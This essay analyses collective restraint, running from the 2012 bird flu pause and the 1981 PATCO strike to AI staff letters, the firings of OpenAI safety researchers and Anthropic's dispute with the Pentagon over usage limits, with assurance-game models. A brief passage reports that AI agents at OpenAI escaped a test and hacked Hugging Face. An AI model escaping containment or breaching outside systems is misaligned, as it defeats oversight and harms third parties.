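The bird flu pause of 2012 had fewer key participants. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had created forms of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 they and other flu researchers, 39 in all, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In January 2013 the researchers announced that work could resume in countries whose governments had settled the rules for it.

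The scientists best able to do the experiments had signed, so the pause did not depend on persuading a reluctant rival. Funders and journals could also see much of what these laboratories were doing. No defection broke the pause, and the researchers ended it themselves. More than a decade later, in July 2026, the US government set a stricter policy that bars federal funding for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, according to Wain-Hobson (2026) in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (GOF, or gain of function, means giving an organism new abilities).

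### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, which nobody can yet make. A mirror organism would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. In December 2024, 38 researchers called for a halt to the creation of mirror life, Axios reported in *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Some of them had spent years working towards the technology, according to Think Global Health.

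Participants at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology later signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes the conference statement and reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major scientific bodies did not impose a moratorium at once.

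In July 2026, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) barred US federal funding for creating mirror organisms. This is not a general ban on privately funded work, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. Scientists met in Singapore in late September to discuss further rules, but no binding global prohibition exists, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In November, Glickstein wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

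The halt has lasted almost two years, but those who observe it have given up almost nothing. Nobody has had to abandon a nearly finished mirror bacterium, and creating one would bring few benefits beyond the scientific achievement, according to the Straits Times article. It will become harder to stop everyone from trying as the task gets easier. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisers warned that progress could allow a wider range of people to try, BBC Science Focus reports. As in a weakest-link game, a single success might be enough to cause the harm.

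Members of this halt would also struggle to agree on what counts as leaving it. Mirror-image molecules are useful in drugs, but the techniques for making them are also steps towards a mirror cell, and scientists disagree about at which step research should stop.

Detection is no further along. News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a "mirror" cell from a normal one?* describes a proposal from October 2026 to look for mirror cells with fluorescent dyes, but nobody has shown that it works on them. Even if detection were perfect, the other laboratories would be very unlikely to punish a cheat in the usual way, by building mirror bacteria of their own, so any deterrent would have to come from the law, funders or employers.

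### The air traffic controllers

The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) guarded against striking with too few people by requiring the support of 80% of all controllers, according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*. As a strike deadline approached in June 1981, members gathered around the country so the union could count how many were ready to walk out. According to NALC, the letter carriers' union, the count was going to fall short, so PATCO's president, Robert Poli, reluctantly accepted a contract. The Christian Science Monitor's *US air traffic controllers reject contract heavily* reported that the members then rejected it by 13,495 votes to 616.

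On 3 August, about 13,000 controllers walked out. The strike was illegal because they were federal employees, and President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. According to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, only 1,650 did, and he fired the other 11,350. The union later lost its right to represent controllers.

The strikers could see how many others had joined them, but they misjudged the government. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* notes that no postal worker had lost a job over an illegal strike in 1970. "I thought Reagan was bluffing," one controller said afterwards. A former union man who had gone into management recalled a PATCO official assuring him that the strike was only for show, to give Reagan an excuse to concede.

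They also thought nobody could replace them, but the government ran the system with about 2,000 controllers who had not struck, 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers. Airlines halved their peak schedules at major airports, and soon about 80% of flights were operating as scheduled. Within four weeks, the government's training school had received more than 45,000 applications.

PATCO's 80% rule was based on how many members would strike, not on how many absences would ground the planes. Other people could take over a large fraction of the strikers' work. Full participation would have removed the 2,000 who stayed at work, but supervisors and the military would still have been available. Butterworth and colleagues put participation at 13,000 of 17,500 members (about 74%) in one passage and at 85% in another, so it is unclear whether the walkout met the union's own rule.

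The ultimatum did not start much of a cascade of exits, since about seven in eight strikers stayed out past the deadline. Many later apologised and asked for their jobs back, but by then it made no difference. One said he had joined because of threats to himself and his family, though he was trying to avoid dismissal at the time and so had a reason to blame others.

### Prediction and hindsight

According to the models, the fission plan of 1939 was unlikely to succeed from the start, because one laboratory could spoil it, the members could not see who else had agreed, and whoever published first would get the credit. Weisskopf recalled that he and his friends "knew this was a hopeless thing but we thought we had to try". Nobody could have used the models to predict that the plan would fail in Paris.

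It is harder to claim that a threshold model predicts the success of 1940. Going through editors was a better design, but the 1939 plan had also involved editors and protected credit for discoveries. The biggest change was the war. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier. This change can be modeled as a drop in his threshold, but only after he had reported it.

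In 1974, the detection-lag condition would probably have predicted that the recombinant DNA pause would hold, because it was short and narrow and cheating offered little reward. Full compliance would have seemed less certain, given how many scientists protested. The same reasoning suggests that the bird flu pause would hold, but the models don't explain why a pause promised for 60 days lasted a year.

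The models explain the outcome of the controllers' strike better than they explain the strikers' behaviour. The June count correctly showed that too few controllers were ready to strike. In August, anyone who knew how many flights the government could handle with its own people could have predicted defeat. But the threat of dismissal made staying out much riskier, so according to the models, more than the one in eight strikers who went back to work should have done so. The rest may not have believed the threat, but that explanation was made after the fact, since nobody had measured their belief in advance.

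If the models are right, restraint on mirror life should hold while nobody can build a mirror cell and weaken as more laboratories come close to building one, unless detection and penalties improve as fast as the technology. This prediction has not yet been tested.

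## Refusals and petitions by staff of AI companies

Employees of AI companies can stop or refuse work without waiting for their employers to agree. A company with thousands of staff may depend on a few hundred researchers, many of whom already know one another. So far, employees have mostly written letters. Signing a letter requires far less sacrifice than walking out, so a long list of names is weak evidence of how many signers would stop work.

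### Project Maven and the OpenAI staff letter

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract in 2019. The software company Palantir then took it over, according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

Signing the letter was fairly safe because Google could hardly dismiss thousands of people at once. A smaller group had less protection in 2024, when Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Some had also occupied offices, which gave Google grounds for dismissal that signing a letter would not have.

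OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Three days later, in an open letter, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. About 500 had signed when the letter became public, and more than 700 of roughly 770 had signed soon afterwards. Journalists reported the rising count, so each employee could see how many colleagues might leave and knew that the others could see it too. Altman returned within days.

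The OpenAI staff had advantages that people halting work over AI risk would lack. According to the letter, Microsoft had jobs for all of them, so they would have lost little by leaving. Many also hoped to take part in a planned share sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. And once nine in ten had signed, a missing name stood out, so some may have signed without much conviction. The staff never had to carry out the threat, so nobody knows how many would have left.

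### The union vote at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, British employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, voted to unionise. Lovely calls this a first for a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable models. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that the employees wanted to stop Google from providing AI for military use. The result publicly showed that enough of them shared this aim to organise around it. Taking part was fairly safe, since British law forbids employers to dismiss people for belonging to a union.

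The vote gave staff no control over contracts, and Google still reached a deal with the Pentagon for classified work. In Britain, even a union that wins statutory recognition has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. British law protects strikers mainly in disputes about their own employment, so a strike over the company's choice of customer would be risky.

Employees at Meta won a small concession on a matter closer to their own jobs. More than 1,600 signed a petition against a programme that collected data on their computer use to train AI models. In June, Meta said employees could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. A company can grant a request like that with little loss, while halting a training run might make it lose its place in the market.

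### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause.

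Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reported more than 1,100 signatures at the launch. The count soon reached 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. The same post includes Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signers at three companies with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
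|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The total later rose to 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who had coined the term "pacing", guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. Her guess implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, but the three companies in the table alone had more than 26,000 people on LinkedIn. By either measure, at least nine in ten employees had not signed, but many of them work in jobs such as sales, and the organisers may never have approached them.

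More than a thousand names appeared together, so few people had to sign a short public list. Signing was also safe at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. An Anthropic employee risked little by agreeing with the head of the company and might have felt awkward about refusing, so a Google employee's signature may be better evidence of conviction.

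John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter was mainly valuable for building shared awareness of the need to coordinate, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This is close to Chwe's account of publicity. An employee who already wanted some way to slow down could now see that hundreds of people at rival companies did too, and that those people could see this too.

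But the signers did not share a view on whether or how to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The cautious wording attracted more signatures but made each one less informative. The letter made it common knowledge that over a thousand insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it or what they would give up for it.

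### Taking the group chat public

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times quotes a group chat among Anthropic employees in which one person wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public."

The people in the chat already knew one another's fears, and each knew that the others knew. Researchers elsewhere could not see the chat. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed Coxon's posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and could assume that people at the other companies had read them too.

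Others then spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote the same day that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". His account fits Kuran's theory of preference falsification, in which each person who speaks makes it safer for the next to do so.

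The researchers may also have been reacting separately to the same news. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a report on the incident in late August, and Coxon resigned within two weeks. He said the report had shocked him. Some of the others might have spoken up that month without him.

Coxon resigned, while Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch made their fears public without resigning or saying whether they would stop work. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may still go to work, especially a safety researcher who hopes to lower that chance.

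Two days after Coxon's resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. Each resignation reduces that leverage, because a researcher who has resigned can no longer threaten to stop work. A group like the Coalition could also ask its members in confidence what they would refuse to do and how many others would have to join them, which a signed letter does not show. Employees give up less by joining than by resigning, but they still have to consider how their employers will react.

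### The dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. Balesni had been trying to organise an industry-wide refusal. In August, he and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to pursue model designs that would stop people from reading the models' written reasoning. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

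In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings about safety. All three deny leaking confidential information. Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right.

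The dismissals could discourage other employees under either account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that their former colleagues no longer knew where the line was. Everyone at the company heard about the firings, so each employee may expect the others to be more cautious. That makes joining a protest look riskier even to someone whose courage has not changed.

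Wang called on employees to take a stand. The letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that staff had posted while threatening to leave in 2023. This time, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people at OpenAI did not comment, at least at first.

### A pledge to walk away

A proposal from May 2026 would ask researchers to promise to step away from work on improving AI models for at least K months, once at least N researchers at each participating company had made the same promise. The author suggested including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A signer could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would first find out which terms researchers might accept. The author was not in a position to run the scheme and invited others to do so.

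If all seven companies must reach N, the outcome depends on the company with the fewest willing researchers. As with a pledge among companies, requiring only five of the seven would make success more likely, but researchers at the other two could keep working.

A website would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company, for example 27 at company A and 98 at company B. This would keep managers from learning how many of their own staff had signed. It would also keep a researcher from learning whether the missing signatures were at her own company, where she might persuade colleagues, or at one where she knew nobody. The counts would also not show how much a company depended on the people who signed. A company might manage for months without 50 junior researchers but struggle without the five people who understand its largest training run.

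The organisers would also have to keep out false names without exposing the real signers. Signers who changed jobs would have to withdraw their names, or the count would include people who no longer did the work that the halt was meant to stop.

Signers could also lose their jobs, and many foreign researchers could then lose their right to stay in the country. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some now have permanent residence or citizenship. People on H-1B visas, which are tied to an employer, usually have up to 60 days to find a new job after losing one. Under US rules, taking part in a strike does not by itself end H-1B status, so the danger comes from being fired for it. A researcher with a family and a pending residence application may therefore need far more colleagues to sign first than a citizen would.

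Researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, and this kind of collective action has fewer precedents there. Leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek would make the pledge easier to trigger, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign. Even a successful walkout at the leading companies might gain only a few months before others caught up.

According to the proposal, the count would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, because a promise to give up months of work is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on a letter. A very low count might also show that governments should not rely on researchers to restrain the industry, but it could discourage a second attempt.

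### The case for organising, and US labour law

In November 2026, supporters of labour organising argued that worried researchers should stay and act together instead of resigning. They reasoned that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen leading ones threatened to walk out. The researchers would not need a recognised union, because US law protects any two employees who act together over their working conditions. The supporters thought that many safety questions count as working conditions, including whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs.

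Researchers at rival companies could also reassure one another. Suppose OpenAI tells its staff to build a model that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise do it first. OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if their company tried to build such a model. If they would, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to fear the other getting ahead. Executives might hesitate to make the same agreement for fear of breaking antitrust law.

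The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. But it does not cover supervisors, including people who use independent judgement to assign or direct other people's work. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. Many leading researchers run teams, so the law may leave out the people whose departure would hurt a company most.

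Legal protection also depends on the purpose of a protest. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may act together on issues beyond their own workplace, but lose protection if the connection to their interests as employees is too weak. In a 2004 case, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against nursing-home workers who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they had acted for the residents' welfare. Researchers who object to a model because it endangers the public might lose for the same reason, but would have a better case if they objected to the automation of their own jobs. The supporters accepted that a company could fire people for striking over a purely public danger, but thought it would be reluctant to lose them.

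The law also treats a refusal less favourably than a walkout. Employees who come to work and accept their pay but decline some of their assigned tasks are generally considered to be on a partial strike, which the Act does not protect. A company could therefore fire researchers who refused to build one design but did the rest of their work normally, even if their complaint concerned working conditions. The same applies to researchers who take the pledge's option of doing only safety research.

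A company may permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, but they remain employees and have a claim to suitable vacancies when they offer to return. If people strike over an employer's unfair labour practices, the employer generally has to give them their jobs back when they offer to return. The law therefore protects strikers more than the supporters claimed when they wrote that a company could fill strikers' jobs and then fire them.

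The antitrust argument is partly right. Unions pursuing their members' own interests have an antitrust exemption that companies lack, but they can lose it by joining with employers to restrain a market. If the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic quietly encouraged their staff to make a deal, that deal could count as the agreement the executives had been afraid to make themselves. Labour law also forbids a company to dominate or fund an employee organisation that deals with it over working conditions, so friendly executives could not safely set one up.

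Even employees with a good legal case may wait years for a result, and by then the model a researcher refused to work on might be obsolete. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay. An employer can defend itself by showing that it would have fired the person anyway, for instance for mishandling confidential information. So researchers would have to rely more on being hard to replace than on the law, as the supporters themselves said.

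Organising could also fail to make AI development safer. If the most worried researchers stop work, their projects may pass to colleagues who worry less. Union members may also care more about other issues than about safety. At Google, the Alphabet Workers Union has concentrated on job security, though one member told Bansal that more powerful demands could come later. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within a year, which gives employees who own shares a financial reason to oppose a halt.

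### How long researchers will be hard to replace

Researchers currently have unusual bargaining power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for talent has pushed pay packages for a few of them into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers on AI regulation. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to the rapid progress of its technology. Curi notes that public pressure had also made executives more willing to accept some rules, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved by themselves.

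Lovely argues that AI researchers' power over their employers is near its peak, because the researchers are trying to automate their own work. If AI systems can do the work of absent researchers, a walkout will slow a company less, just as supervisors and military controllers reduced the effect of the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike.

Automation could give some researchers more bargaining power for a while, though. If AI systems did everything except one step that only ten people knew how to perform, those ten could stop the process by refusing to do it. Ten people can also agree on a plan more easily than a thousand can. They would lose this power once AI systems could do the last step too, and the company would have a strong reason to automate that step first. Researchers also have less power if progress depends mainly on computing capacity, because the machines keep running during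 a walkout.

Other technology workers already have less job security. Companies have laid off close to 400,000 of them since 2025, according to Bansal, and many see fewer alternatives if they lose their jobs. This insecurity has also made them more interested in unions. A union member at Google said that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. Workers may become more willing to strike while companies find it easier to do without them.

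### Has anyone stopped work?

As of December 2026, no staff work stoppage over AI risk at a major AI company appears to be on public record, though a small or brief one could easily have gone unreported.

Security guards at these companies' offices have come closer to a strike. In August, Anthropic told staff in San Francisco to work from home for two days because its security contractor had warned that guards might walk out. The guards' union said it had not threatened a walkout on those days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reported that about 14,000 guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorised a strike in September. The guards work for staffing agencies, and their dispute was about labour practices.

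The researchers' letters don't show that any of them would strike. Somebody might sign a letter with ten others but stop work only if 500 others did too, and none of the letters recorded how many others each signer would need before striking. Some researchers may have slowed down without telling anyone. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Mishkin wrote that it was "a great time to pace" and suggested taking a long lunch. A cautious person can follow her advice at little risk, but colleagues who notice an empty desk can't tell whether it is a protest, so it doesn't bring them closer to joining.

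## Refusing terms of use: AI suppliers, deployers and the Pentagon

An AI company that refuses to allow certain uses of its models gives up much less than it would in a halt, but a customer who dislikes the limits can look for another supplier. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, looked for other suppliers in 2026 after Anthropic refused two uses of its model Claude.

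### What the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. In autumn 2025 it approached Anthropic about adding Claude to an internal platform, GenAI.mil, and asked for wording permitting "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic later told a court it had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

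Those two covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to power them. Better models could therefore remove his objection to the weapons, but would make the surveillance he feared easier.

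The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not restrict the armed forces' lawful use of a tool they have bought. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in an email that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons (The Next Web, 2026). Amodei objected that the Pentagon's draft would remove both limits, since the law permits some domestic surveillance. In a leaked memo quoted by Lovely, he told staff that near the end of the negotiations the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

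On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The measures also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

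### The companies that accepted

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to contracts for "all lawful purposes" before Anthropic's talks collapsed, and that xAI had also accepted some classified work. Sam Altman nevertheless told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Within hours of the collapse, he announced a new deal with the Pentagon. He had been negotiating it while voicing those limits in public, according to The Atlantic, as relayed by the news site Hvylya.

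OpenAI may not have seen this as giving in. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to enforce its limits in other ways, such as keeping its models in the cloud and off weapons, and having researchers with security clearances track their use. Lovely thinks the safeguards that Anthropic's rivals accepted are easy to get around at best. Outsiders can hardly settle the question while the work is classified.

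By May, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had also accepted "any lawful use" for classified work. Google had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, so accepting the term did not break any public rule of its own.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter. They asked both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

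The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, about half of them anonymous, and said the organisers had verified that every signer was a current employee. Nearly 1,000 Google employees eventually signed, about 0.5% of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company, most of whom don't work on AI. At OpenAI, more than 100 signed, a little over 1% of the staff. Some employees of the two companies also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy, according to Fortune. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work, but Google signed its deal.

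The letter's argument holds for two companies that would each refuse if they were sure the other would too. But xAI had already agreed, so a Google executive who knew every company's position would also have known that the Pentagon could do without Google. The letter also showed the views of some of the staff, which are weak evidence of what their employers would do. Altman's statement was not much better evidence, because a supplier that can take over a rival's contract has a reason to encourage the rival to refuse.

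### How a buyer can divide its suppliers

The Pentagon needs only one willing supplier whose model is good enough, so a joint refusal is close to a weakest-link problem, in which one supplier's acceptance can defeat it. A buyer can also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, without the developer's continuing help.

Bargaining with each supplier separately gives the buyer further advantages. Suppose suppliers A and B could each do the work. If both refuse the buyer's terms, the buyer accepts their limits, which is worth 8 to each of them. If only one accepts the terms, it gets a contract worth 5, after allowing for its dislike of the terms. If both accept, they share the work and get 2 each. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

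| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 8 | 0 |
| A accepts | 5 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, and A does better to refuse if it is more than 40% sure that B will. Suppose the buyer threatens to punish a lone refuser, so that the payoff from refusing alone falls from 0 to −3. A then needs to be more than 62.5% sure that B will refuse. The threat has to be credible, however, and a buyer that depends on both suppliers can't easily punish both.

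The buyer could instead offer a bonus of 4 to a supplier that signs alone. A supplier that accepts then gets 9 if the other refuses and 2 if the other accepts, while a supplier that refuses gets 8 and 0 in the same two cases. Accepting is better either way, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and telling A whether B plans to refuse no longer helps. If both suppliers see this, both sign and the buyer never pays the bonus. Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract works in the same way, except that its bonus helps a group cooperate. The Pentagon may not have needed to offer anything extra, since Anthropic's exit left more work for whoever signed.

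The example assumes that the buyer gives in if everyone refuses, but a government does not have to. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods for national defence, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that this threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the supply chain label implied that Anthropic was a danger to it.

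### The cost of refusing alone

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and struck them down permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes the four-page memo by Michael that justified the designation. He wrote it after the government had already taken two of the three measures Lin was reviewing. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models, but the government later abandoned that claim.

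On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

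Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority's reading of the law could apply to every government contractor. If that is right, the ruling makes refusal riskier for other suppliers that train their models to decline certain tasks. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, which was still pending.

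A win for Anthropic would reduce the punishment for refusing alone, but would not bring back the contract. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In the example, the payoff for refusing alone would go from −3 back to 0, which helps only if A thinks B might refuse too.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, so most of the claimed loss must come from elsewhere. The company still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier with one large government customer might not have survived being blacklisted.

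Replacing Claude took time. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military kept using them in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move to other suppliers was nearly complete. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept little from the military for long, though it may have delayed some uses.

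Anthropic has kept some bargaining power because its newer model, Mythos, is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, and the government was still discussing its use in August. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November he told CNBC Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a wider ban than the two limits Amodei had described.

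### Thresholds among deployers

Deployers, who use models or offer them to others, have thresholds too. Suppose ten insurers handle claims with the same model, and each comes to believe that the risks of continuing to use it amount to a loss of 4. An insurer that gives up AI alone loses 10, because its rivals settle claims faster and more cheaply. Each rival that also stops reduces this loss by 1. If k rivals have stopped, stopping is worthwhile only when 10 − k is less than 4. Every insurer therefore has a threshold of 7, so none stops first.

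If another model could do the same work and switching cost only 3, each insurer would switch without waiting for the others. Deployers can therefore abandon a particular model quickly and still use almost as much AI. The developer they leave may change its model, but they may also move to a competitor whose model has the same faults.

Cloud hosts, which rent out computing capacity and sell access to models, face a similar problem. A host that drops a popular model may lose customers to one that keeps it. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, so dropping Claude would hurt their investments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude and work for the Pentagon. Hegseth's original ban would have forced them to choose between selling Claude and working for the Pentagon, but the narrower letter did not.

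Public agencies seldom lose customers to one another, but one that stops alone may have to explain why its work has become slower or more expensive. Officials may find it easier to stop once several other agencies have, because they can then point to common practice.

The Pentagon dispute led many agencies to stop using Claude, but they acted on Trump's order. MeriTalk reports that eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury, issued final orders ending their use of Anthropic's products, and that Lin ruled against those orders too. Their stopping together doesn't show how many other agencies each would have needed to see stop before stopping by choice. The Pentagon's ban on Claude in defence contracts also removes contractors' fear of falling behind a rival, since it applies to all of them.

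Some deployers have restricted a model without such an order. In February 2023, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and several other large banks reportedly limited their staff's use of ChatGPT. Early in 2025, Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices or official work. Worries about confidential data probably explain much of this, and each deployer may have decided separately. They also had little to lose, since few of the banks could have come to depend on ChatGPT, which was then only three months old, and the governments could use chatbots other than DeepSeek.

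## Statements and pauses by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, leaders of the largest AI companies have repeatedly said the companies may need to slow down together. Whether talking would be enough to bring this about depends on what each company would do if it were sure the others had stopped. It would stop too in an assurance game but keep training in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which game are the companies in?

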